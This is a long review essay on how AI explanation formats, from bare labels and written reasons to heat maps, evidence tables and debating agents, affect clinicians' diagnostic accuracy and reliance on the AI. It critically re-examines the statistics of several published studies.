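Besides the lay people described earlier, the researchers tested 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on a much harder task. Each participant saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, such as eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, without patient histories, and typed up to three diagnoses for each. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier would be right about 79% of the time.

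Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The label alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, while the language model's reasons raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four formats.

In the news coverage, Zewe wrote that clinicians performed best with only the prediction and no explanation, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* repeated the claim. This is true of the group averages, but the 8.1-point gap between the label alone and the written reasons was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better. With about 38 physicians per format, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A hospital that switched off its explanations because of this result would be acting on a difference that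 may be due to chance.

Written reasons did have one measurable benefit, which was that the physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better. The correlation was 0.49 with the language model's text and 0.08 without AI, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The benefit held even when the label was wrong, while the other formats made the match worse. This could matter more in practice than a few points of accuracy, because a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. The result also runs against the usual worry that people trust fluent text too easily. Xu and colleagues think the physicians were wary of the language model and so thought harder about each case, though they did not test this.

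Among lay people, the formats differed mainly in how far they moved opinion toward the AI's label. Heat maps raised accuracy by 9.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15.3 when it was wrong. Similar photographs raised it by 10.9 and lowered it by 17.0. The four formats rank in the same order for gains and losses, with these two between the label alone and the written reasons, both reported earlier. The loss was about 1.7 times the gain for the label alone and 1.6 times for each of the other three. None of the explanations helped people much to tell right labels from wrong ones. Lay people also trusted a poor written explanation of a right label more than a poor heat map or a poor set of similar photographs.

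### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Wrong labels barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. The estimated changes range from zero to 2.1 points, and none is significant. According to the published abstract in Stanford's *All Publications*, experienced physicians "remained resilient". How far a developer can rely on that resilience depends partly on how accurate these physicians were to begin with.

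Wrong advice could do the physicians little damage because they had few right answers to lose. Each saw about 2.5 photographs with a wrong label. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, a physician would get 2.5 × 0.115 = 0.29 of these right, or roughly one photograph for every three or four physicians. This is a floor effect, where a score starts so low that it has little room to fall. The lay people chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time unaided, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy far more.

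The accuracy floor also hides one kind of over-reliance. Suppose a physician looks at a photograph of Lyme disease and thinks it is ringworm. The system suggests eczema, and she changes her answer to eczema. She has accepted wrong advice, but her accuracy stays at zero. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how often physicians gave the system's wrong label with how often they would have given it without its advice.

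Xu and colleagues offer the medical students as a check, because the students did the same task and were more often "deferential", meaning that all their right answers came on photographs the AI had also got right. But this definition mixes up deference and ignorance. A physician who ignored the AI on 2.5 photographs, and was right 11.5% of the time, would miss all of them with a probability of 0.885 to the power of 2.5, or 74%, so she would usually count as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would count as deferential even more often. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential physicians were less accurate to begin with, since the definition partly selects for low accuracy.

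Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows, while a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence. This is a plausible reason for the difference, and clinical experience probably gives some protection, though how much is unknown. That protection weakened when physicians saw the AI's advice before forming their own opinion, which the section on daily use discusses.

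Any resistance to the AI's suggestions made the physicians less accurate. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, but it would have been right about 79% of the time if they had always copied the AI's label. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, so many physicians evidently ranked the AI's suggestion second or third. By the standard of appropriate reliance, their main fault was relying on the AI too little, so a more persuasive format might have helped them.

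### Why the two experiments differ

The main reason is that Xu and colleagues changed the explanation but kept the label the same in their dermatology experiment, while Spitzer and colleagues changed the prompt, which also changed the diagnosis. Part of the radiologists' gain therefore came from better advice, which the dermatology experiment excluded.

The tasks also differed in how easily readers could check a reason. The radiologists had a written case, so a step such as "masses in the liver suggest spread" referred to something on the page. The primary care physicians had only a photograph. If the model's reason was a scaly border, they had to judge from the photograph whether the skin was scaly and whether that mattered. The emergency physician would have the same difficulty with her X-ray. She can confirm a fever of 38.6 °C in seconds, but checking a statement about the texture of a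 shadow on the film requires skill in reading X-rays, which she may lack.

Clinicians need some expertise to check a reason, though less than they need to think of it. The radiologists were working in their own specialty and had 13.6 years of experience on average, while the primary care physicians were working outside theirs and averaged six years in practice. Even subspecialists reading cases from their own field gained 13.0 points from step-by-step reasoning over no AI, so the format did more than make up for missing knowledge.

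The primary care physicians saw reasons invented after the classification, though this doesn't mean the radiologists saw genuine reasoning. GPT-4V received the photograph, the classifier's label and instructions to explain the reason for that diagnosis, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else. Those instructions leave no room for doubt or a competing diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the text sound more confident.

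The first half is doubtful. The sample of step-by-step reasoning that Spitzer and colleagues print names the melanoma first and then continues, "This diagnosis is based on several key findings", so these reasons also came after the label. The sample even lists the removal of the woman's eye under "Pathological Confirmation", although the case includes no laboratory result. If the other answers followed this pattern, "chain of thought" was in effect a long justification of an answer already given.

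Another difference is that flaws in the explanations were much harder to catch in the dermatology experiment than in the radiology experiment. In the radiology experiment, a single model produced the diagnosis and the explanation, and every wrong step-by-step diagnosis came with an explanation that also contained errors, which a careful reader could catch. In the dermatology experiment, the language model had to make the best case for another model's label. Xu and colleagues report that its explanations for lay people rarely described signs that were not there, but often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly.

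Written explanations may have had the same small benefit in both experiments. The 95% interval for written reasoning over a short answer runs from +0.3 to +14.2 points among the radiologists, and the interval for written reasons over the label alone runs from −20.7 to +4.4 among the primary care physicians. A benefit of between 0.3 and 4.4 points would fit both. Neither experiment's best estimate falls in that range, so a real difference between the experiments is more likely, but it may be much smaller than the 15 points that separate the estimates.

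### Reasons in the dermatologist's own terms

A developer can also build the system to give as its reasons the features a specialist would look for. This is less common. According to *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, 17 of 26 papers on explainable tools for skin cancer used image-based explanations, most often heat maps, and eight used text based on concepts dermatologists know.

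Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, took the less common route. They asked 14 dermatologists to mark the features that justified the diagnosis in 3,611 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles. Examples are thick branching lines, grey patterns and black dots near the edge. The system learned to detect each feature, and it diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features. The physician saw the features in words and outlined on the image, which avoids the guesswork of a heat map. The reasons really did come before the label, because the rule turned detected features into a diagnosis. (The network might still detect a feature for odd reasons of its own.)

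The researchers then tested 116 clinicians in three rounds:

| | No AI | Label only | Label with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with wrong labels | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles) by less than a point over the label alone, which was not significant. Agreement with wrong labels also rose, which would be worrying if the effect were real, but this was not significant either. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses clearly rose, by 12%, as did their trust in the system, by 18%, so measuring only attitudes would have made the explanations look far more successful than they were.

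The effect of the explanations varied with experience. Clinicians who regularly used the magnifying technique and took part in scientific discussions about it gained the most from the explanations. Those who rarely used it had done best with the label alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the explanations. This fits the idea that readers need some knowledge to check a reason, even one given in familiar terms.

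*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a revised system with 76 dermatologists. This time accuracy improved, from 79.9% with the label alone to 82.7% with the explanation. The gain was statistically significant but modest and uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons for the better result. The classifier was more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after every image. Most useful to a designer, the new system showed only the feature it was most confident about, whereas the old one showed every feature it detected, including the doubtful ones. Showing one reliable feature may help more than showing several of mixed quality, but the experiment can't prove this because all of these things changed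 together. The dermatologists also always saw the images with the label alone first and with explanations second, so part of the gain could come from a second look. The researchers think this unlikely, since physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

One of the changes in the 2025 system was a separate output for the diagnosis, which the researchers added to raise accuracy and trained partly on images without marked features. This made the explanation less faithful by design, because the displayed feature no longer decided the label. The 2025 system was still the one that made dermatologists more accurate, although the 2024 system had a tighter link between reason and label.

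The 2025 team also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. When dermatologists agreed with the system, their gaze paused 14.2 times per image with the label alone and 16.7 times with an explanation. When they disagreed, the figures were 19.6 and 22.7. Disagreement thus added more pauses than explanations did. We can't tell from the counts whether the dermatologists were testing the system's reason or just hesitating.

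### Similar cases

Similar cases let the physician check a label by comparison instead of by reading a written explanation. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed four earlier films beside each label, all with physician-confirmed diagnoses. If the system suggested fluid around the lung, the physician saw four clear examples of it and judged whether her patient's film looked like them.

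The 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three in each format. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar films | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| Heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Label alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |

The 70% that Solomon and colleagues call the highest overall accuracy covers only the films the AI got right. Across all films, accuracy was about three percentage points higher with similar cases than with the label alone, and the confidence intervals overlap so widely that the difference could be chance. The floor effect also casts doubt on their conclusion that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. Without AI, physicians got only 24% of the films the AI got wrong right,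 probably because those films were hard for everyone.

Similar films may help physicians who are unsure. When physicians had little confidence in their answer, they were right about 30% of the time with similar films, 15% with the label alone and 10% with a heat map. On films where the AI was right, radiologists also seemed to do worse with heat maps (50%) than with the label alone (60%). Each person saw only three films per format, so these subgroups are tiny and the figures are better treated as ideas to test in a larger study.

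Retrieval shows examples only of the label the system has chosen, and testing it on more participants wouldn't fix that. If the man with the cough has heart failure and the system suggests pneumonia, the physician sees four films of pneumonia and none of heart failure. Xu and colleagues chose the photographs with the predicted diagnosis that most resembled the patient's, which makes a wrong label look even more convincing. They still suggest similar images as a safer format for the public, because comparing images takes more effort than accepting a written explanation. Similar images misled lay people less than written reasons did, but more than the label alone.

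### Laying out the reasons on the screen

A conversational system can present the same reasons as text or as a diagram. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four formats: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, and text with the key evidence highlighted. In the study, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions such as early cancer and tuberculosis. They read each case for up to 90 seconds, saw the chatbot's diagnosis, opened its explanation and chose one of three answers. The researchers also varied how often the chatbot was wrong.

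| | Accuracy | Time per case | Mental load | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 s | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 s | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 s | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 s | 7.9 | 4.2 |

Layout had no significant effect on accuracy, but accuracy had almost no room to improve. The doctors got 95.5% right even with the less reliable chatbot, so the experiment can't show which layout protects against bad advice.

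Flowcharts were the slowest layout for doctors to use and the most tiring. Decision trees were the least tiring and, with the reliable chatbot, the fastest, at 79 seconds. With the less reliable chatbot, trees took 28 seconds longer (107 seconds), while tables took only 6 seconds longer. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spend the extra time verifying. If so, the branches of a tree may help a doctor trace where the reasoning went wrong, which would make the delay worthwhile. It is equally possible that a wrong tree is just confusing.

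Eight of the 22 doctors preferred highlighted text and five preferred the tree. Some said they liked highlighted text because they were used to it. Chu and colleagues recommend either combining the two, with a tree for the structure and text for the evidence, or letting the doctor switch between them. That seems sensible, as long as nobody takes the trust score as a sign of safety.

### Matching the format to the user

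The evidence favours step-by-step reasoning for specialists who can check it, and a few strong reasons over a long list, but it does not support one best format.

| Format | Who used it | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score | Xu and colleagues' primary care physicians | Largest average gain, though possibly by chance | No clue to which labels are wrong |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists | 7.2 points over a short answer, partly from better advice | Readers accepted faulty reasoning as readily as sound reasoning |
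| Five-item differential | Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists | Names alternatives to consider | Readers followed a wrong first item 63% to 80% of the time |
| Written reasons for a fixed label | Xu and colleagues' primary care physicians and lay people | Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better | Misled lay people more than any other format |
| Heat map | Xu and colleagues' lay people and Solomon and colleagues' physicians | Little or none over the label alone | The reader has to guess what the model noticed |
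| Named features, outlined on the image | Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists | 2.8 points over the label alone when the system showed only its surest feature | Trust and confidence can rise without accuracy |
| Similar cases | Solomon and colleagues' physicians | Possibly helpful when the physician is unsure | Every example supports the system's own label |
| Decision tree | Chu and colleagues' general practitioners | Lowest mental load | Slow when the system is unreliable |
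| Highlighted text | Chu and colleagues' general practitioners | Familiar, and the most popular layout | Highest trust, with no gain in accuracy |

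## Presenting evidence for and against each diagnosis

Nearly all of these formats start from the system's answer and support it. If the emergency physician suspects heart failure and the label is "pneumonia", she gets reasons to drop her idea but little help in testing it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The physician chooses which diagnoses to look into, and the system gives her the evidence for and against each, usually without recommending one.

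Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always announces a decision and then gives the reasons for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Their preference is a poor guide to which friend would help a doctor more, because participants in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray study preferred the format that served them worst when the AI was wrong.

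### The argument against recommending

Miller's argument has roughly these steps:

1. People diagnose by noticing something that needs explaining, thinking of a few possible causes, and looking for evidence that supports each cause or rules it out.
2. The people who do this well look for evidence against their favourite explanation as well as for it.
3. A system that recommends and defends an answer gives evidence for that answer and against its rivals, and leaves out the rest.
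4. Explaining the answer does not solve this. Many people barely engage with explanations, and those who do end up thinking about the machine's reasoning when they should be thinking about the patient.
5. So when a clinician is accountable for an important decision and has time to explore it, the system should help her test her own hypotheses instead of supplying one.

The philosopher Charles Peirce called the reasoning in step 1 abduction, and Gary Klein's research on expert decision-makers describes something similar. For step 2, Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This supports looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis more than it supports laying out all the options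 evenly.

Step 4 rests largely on experiments with lay people who had little at stake, as Miller acknowledges. The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from step 3. A system could recommend "pneumonia" and also list the evidence against it, which would correct the one-sidedness without withholding anything. To justify withholding the recommendation, Miller also needs the claim that people who see a recommendation fixate on it. The research on over-reliance supports that claim, but many of the same experiments found that people did better on average with the recommendation than without it.

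### One patient presented both ways

A one-sided argument about the man with the cough might read: "This is most likely pneumonia. The X-ray shows a dense patch in the lower right lung, and he has a temperature of 38.6 °C. Fluid from heart failure usually shows on both sides with an enlarged heart, and would not explain the fever." Every sentence could be true, but the argument mentions heart failure only to dismiss it and leaves out the tablets he skipped.

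If the physician asks about both diagnoses, an evaluative system could show her this:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Dense patch in the lower right lung; temperature of 38.6 °C | Heart failure and skipped tablets offer another cause for his breathlessness | Whether he is coughing up discoloured phlegm |
| Heart failure | Known heart failure; skipped tablets | Patch on one side only; heart of normal width; fever | His level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases |

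The last column helps the physician decide what to do next. The table also makes it easier to notice that the man could have both conditions, since a chest infection can make heart failure suddenly worse. The one-sided argument presents the diagnoses as mutually exclusive, and a physician who followed it might give him antibiotics but forget to treat the excess fluid.

A table like this can also make a weak diagnosis look strong. A designer who wants both rows to look fair could add the cough and the breathlessness to the evidence for heart failure. Heart failure would then have four items in its favour and pneumonia two, although the added symptoms are common in both conditions and barely help to tell them apart.

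The remedy is to show how strong each item is. Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports a hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and the weights of independent findings add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the ratios for pneumonia over heart failure, with logarithms to base 2:

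| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on one side only | 4 | +2.0 |
| Fever | 3 | +1.6 |
| Heart of normal width | 2 | +1.0 |
| Known heart failure and skipped tablets | 1/6 | −2.6 |
| Cough and breathlessness | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **+2.0** |

If the physician considered the two diagnoses equally likely beforehand, and the man has only one of them, the total gives pneumonia a probability of 80%. Leaving out the fourth row, as the one-sided argument does, would raise that to 96%. At 96% she might start antibiotics without further tests, but at 80% a BNP test looks worthwhile.

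Miller's example is a prototype screen for skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. It highlights three as likely and lets the doctor open each one. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the supporting evidence includes the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding, and the opposing evidence includes its asymmetric shape and itchiness. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that uses weight of evidence to do something similar for images of skin lesions.

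### The cost in time and lost advice

Reading evidence for several diagnoses takes longer than reading one answer, and clinicians may not bother. Kornowicz (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* with 375 lay people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

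| Help given | Score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| All the evidence, no recommendation | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and all the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, so evaluative AI may have come last by chance. But people using it were significantly slower than those given no help or only a recommendation, and there was no sign of the improvement that Miller's argument predicts. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened both sides of the evidence every time. When asked afterwards how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the person's characteristics, compared with 3.1 in the group without AI, even though evaluative AI is meant to keep people thinking.

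Le and colleagues got a better result. According to Kornowicz, their participants sorted houses into low, medium and high prices, and made better decisions with the hypothesis-driven version without taking longer. One difference is that Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, while Kornowicz hid it behind buttons. A designer should probably show the strongest evidence on each side by default. Neither experiment tested clinicians, and Kornowicz's AI was only slightly better than the people it advised, so its advice could not have helped them much in any format.

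Miller anticipated some of this. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach probably won't reduce mental effort. But he argues that people will engage more with a process that follows their own way of thinking and leaves them in control. He also limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. This limit is sensible, but it excludes a lot of medicine, including most of the X-rays an emergency physician looks at on a night shift.

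Withholding the recommendation can lead to worse decisions when the system is more accurate than the clinician. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, for example, benefited greatly from the label alone. A table of evidence without a label would have to help them nearly as much to be worth using, and they might not know how to weigh the signs in it. Some clinicians also want a clear answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for time-critical emergencies, one interviewee said that a label of "medium risk" would leave them wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

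Miller answers that an evaluative system can still filter out unlikely diagnoses, so clinicians keep some of the benefit of its accuracy. But filtering is also a kind of recommendation, and if the system removes the right diagnosis, the physician may stop looking for it, much as the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study trusted an incomplete list of five. Weighting the evidence also recommends a diagnosis, because anyone can see which total is highest. Weighting seems acceptable, though, since the physician can see what each total consists of and dispute each part.

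Listing evidence without a recommendation has an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because it gives clinicians nothing to overrule. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation, especially if it stayed in the patient's record.

### Comparing observations in cerebral palsy

Clinicians who can check a prediction against their own observations may not need the system to withhold it. Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following a Norwegian team building software to predict cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement. Its model estimates an infant's risk from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the software on nine infants, and one of the researchers observed the clinicians for 73 hours.

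The developers had assumed that the clinicians would want to know how the model worked. They asked the clinicians directly but got no useful answers, so they decided to show only the predictions and wait for questions. The model predicted a 1% risk for the first infant. This matched the clinicians' opinion, and they shrugged. The prediction for the second infant was also 1%, but this time the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. Hanne, a specialist in the condition, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

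A disagreement between clinicians led the developers to add a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. One clinician had seen signs of cerebral palsy in an infant and two hadn't. She replayed the same ten seconds until the others nodded, and hardly anyone spoke. The graph let clinicians find and replay the parts with high scores. For the third infant, the overall risk was 8%, and the graph rose towards the end. Hanne watched that part again, noticed a clenched fist, and explained that without other signs this was usually a coincidence.

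The system predicted a 76% risk for the eighth infant, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI, and it does support the physician's own examination in the way Miller recommends. But it is only partly evaluative, because the system still gave its verdict and offered no evidence for any alternative. Hanne said she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw, but the graph showed only *when* the predicted risk was high, and the clenched fist was her own guess at the reason. Clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the system and trust it more than they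 should, a risk Sporsem and colleagues call an "illusion of understanding".

The case study is good evidence about what these clinicians found useful, but it can't show whether the graph made them more accurate, because clinicians usually can't make a confident diagnosis until the child is one or two years old. The clinicians also saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment, which protected the infants but made the setting unlike normal use. Two of the researchers were also informants in the study, and the hospital and university may profit if the software reaches the market.

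### A devil's advocate

Rudolph's trainees suggest a simpler design than a full table, in which the system challenges the diagnosis the clinician currently favours. The physician enters her diagnosis first. The system then searches the record for findings that the diagnosis can't explain, expected findings that are missing, and other conditions that would fit better. If she enters "heart failure" for the man with the cough, it raises one short objection, that heart failure does not account for his fever or for a patch on only one side, without telling her the answer.

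An AI that plays devil's advocate will also object to correct diagnoses. If it objects equally strongly to every diagnosis, its objections don't help physicians tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, and physicians will either learn to skip them or sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis because of them. The AI therefore has to be able to report that it found no strong objection, and developers should check that it does so more often when the diagnosis is right.

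### Two opinions and no verdict

Federico Cabitza and his colleagues in Milan have the clinician act as a judge. The system presents a case for each of two competing diagnoses, and the clinician decides between them. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, describes this "judicial" design as one kind of "frictional AI", the group's name for systems that deliberately make the user stop and think. Either a single system gives both opinions or two systems appear to disagree. Fregosi thinks clinicians may find the second version more credible because human experts also disagree.

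*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists, who looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays of the spine. They first recorded a diagnosis on their own. Then they saw two heat maps, one supporting "fracture" and the other "no fracture", and could change their diagnosis. Accuracy was no worse overall with the maps, and it improved significantly among the experienced clinicians (p = 0.045). Less experienced clinicians did not improve significantly, perhaps because weighing two explanations at once was too demanding.

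These results concern clinicians' decisions, so they are more relevant than most research on two-sided designs. But the clinicians always saw the X-ray alone first and then with the maps, and the study had no group that viewed the X-ray twice without the maps. It also had no group that received a single recommendation, so it can't show that giving clinicians two opinions is better than giving them one.

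Fregosi has planned that comparison with at least 50 clinicians and medical students, who will each diagnose ten written cases. In half the cases they get a single recommendation that is right 80% of the time. In the other half, the judicial design gives them two opposed diagnoses, one of which is always right. Copying the recommendation every time would score 80%, while picking between the two diagnoses at random would score 50%. Fregosi predicts that the judicial design will give clinicians a stronger sense of control and perhaps more confidence, but that the single recommendation will produce more accurate diagnoses, which would make it better for patients.

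The arguments in this design also don't have to be factual. Fregosi calls them "perorative", meaning that they are meant to make the most persuasive case for each side. Courts can tolerate partisan lawyers because each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses and there are rules about evidence. A radiologist with two heat maps has neither safeguard, so a developer who uses this design should check every factual claim on both sides.

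### Debates between AI agents

Language models can also argue with each other before a clinician sees anything. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes DxChain, a system that does this for uncertain diagnoses. An "Angel" agent collects the findings that support a diagnosis, and a "Devil" agent looks for contrary findings, errors in reasoning and overlooked alternatives. A judge agent raises or lowers its confidence in the diagnosis after each exchange, and at the end it keeps, changes or drops the diagnosis.

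On a set of real hospital records of heart patients, DxChain named the main diagnosis correctly 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the same language model without the added steps. When Lv and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time on 1,000 cases, the debate did not raise accuracy, which was 86.7% before they added it and 86.3% after. The debate did improve the match between the system's full list of diagnoses and the patient's actual conditions, which matters for patients who have many. No clinician took part, so these results don't show whether reading such a debate would help or mislead one.

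Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, did put a debate in front of clinicians. Their system, MDTRoom, imitates the meetings in which hospital specialists discuss a difficult patient, and it is meant for rare diseases. It works in four stages:

1. The clinician describes the patient in ordinary prose. A language model sorts the description into symptoms, lab results and so on, and the clinician corrects any mistakes.
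2. The clinician picks the AI specialists to invite, such as a cardiologist and a neurologist.
3. The agents debate in rounds. The screen shows each agent's current diagnosis, the findings it relies on and any change of mind, and flags findings that agents interpret differently.
4. The clinician can send a correction to particular agents, who then reconsider.

Twelve participants with clinical backgrounds each worked on two cases, one using MDTRoom and one reading the same agents' debate as a single long transcript. With MDTRoom, they found it much easier to follow how opinions changed (6.2 against 3.8 out of 7) and to see why the agents disagreed (5.6 against 3.3). They also reported less mental effort, and all 12 preferred it. Their confidence in the diagnosis was about the same with both.

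Kuai and colleagues don't report how often the participants got the diagnosis right. Both conditions included the debate, so the comparison shows that people prefer an organised debate to a long block of text, but not whether they need a debate. The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 27, and the youngest was 20 with one year of experience.

Their comments on using it are more informative. Six of them said that the flagged disagreements drew their attention to unusual findings, such as a bone marrow result, that made the case hard. This seems the most promising use of a debate, because it shows a busy doctor where to look without telling her what to conclude. Seven already had a diagnosis in mind and checked which agents agreed with it, which is close to what Miller hoped for, provided they also read the arguments of the agents who disagreed. But four went straight to the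 final consensus and worked backwards. They were using the debate as a recommendation with a long explanation, and it may look more trustworthy than it is. If one language model plays all the specialists, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between several human doctors.

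## Arguing for a treatment

After diagnosing pneumonia, the emergency physician has to decide how to treat it. Antibiotics are an easy choice. But suppose that a few hours later the man with the cough is in intensive care with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. His blood pressure is dangerously low. Intravenous fluid may raise it, but he also has heart failure, and the fluid may end up in his lungs. Vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, raise the pressure without adding much fluid but can disturb the heart's rhythm. A system that recommends one of these treatments has to argue for an action, and no later scan or biopsy will show whether it was the best one.

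### Why treatment is harder to argue for than a label

The effect of fluid on this man is the difference between what happens to him with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody ever observes both. If he recovers after a litre of fluid, he might have recovered faster on a vasopressor. Developers therefore estimate effects from other patients, and hospital records can mislead them because doctors choose treatments for a reason. In this invented example, a vasopressor saves lives in mild and severe cases alike:

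| | Deaths with the vasopressor | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All cases | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The totals make the drug look harmful because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. A model can correct for this only if the records show how sick each patient was.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis model, from the records of 18,143 patients. Every four hours, the model assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose it estimates will give patients in that state the best chance of survival. Patients in the same state can still differ in ways a doctor at the bedside would notice.

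The missing outcomes also make such a model hard to test. Researchers average the outcomes of past patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors did what the model would have recommended. The rebuilt model scored 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, but such a score depends on fewer patients when fewer doctors acted as the model recommends.

Doctors also disagree about which treatment is right. One patient in the study was a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure who had already received both treatments. Her own clinician increased the vasopressor and left the fluid alone. Most of the senior physicians who judged her case without AI recommended the opposite, as did the model. Researchers can't sort such advice into right and wrong, so they can only measure agreement and can't count over-reliance and under-reliance as they would for a label.

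Even perfect knowledge of the effects would not determine the best treatment for every patient, because patients value outcomes differently and a system cannot learn a patient's values from a scan. Suppose intensive radiotherapy raises the chance of controlling a lung tumour by 20 percentage points over a gentler course, but also raises the chance of lasting lung damage by 10 points. The gentler course is then better for anyone who considers lung damage more than twice as bad as failing to control the tumour.

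### What a treatment argument has to contain

An argument for a label can stop at the evidence for the label. For a treatment, the physician needs six things:

- **Goal:** what the treatment should achieve and by when, such as a safe blood pressure within the hour. Two doctors who disagree about a dose may really have different goals.
- **Expected benefit:** how much better this option is likely to do than another, with a range. "Will help" gives her nothing to weigh against the harms.
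- **Harms:** what could go wrong, how often, and what makes it likelier in this patient, such as his heart failure.
- **Alternatives:** the other reasonable options, including waiting, with their own benefits and harms. A two-sided table of the kind used for competing diagnoses would do.
- **What would change the advice:** the test result or response that should make her stop or switch.
- **Source of the evidence:** a trial, a guideline or the records of similar patients. She needs to know which, because records can mislead in the way the table of deaths shows.

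### Clinicians take the advice apart

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four real sepsis patients from a hospital database. They judged the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw the AI's recommendation as plain text. For the third, they also saw a chart of the features that had determined the patient's state, and for the fourth, a chart that ranked five treatments and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each.

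Explanations improved clinicians' opinions of the system but did not change their decisions. The feature chart raised ratings of the system's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. But clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever format they saw, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice.

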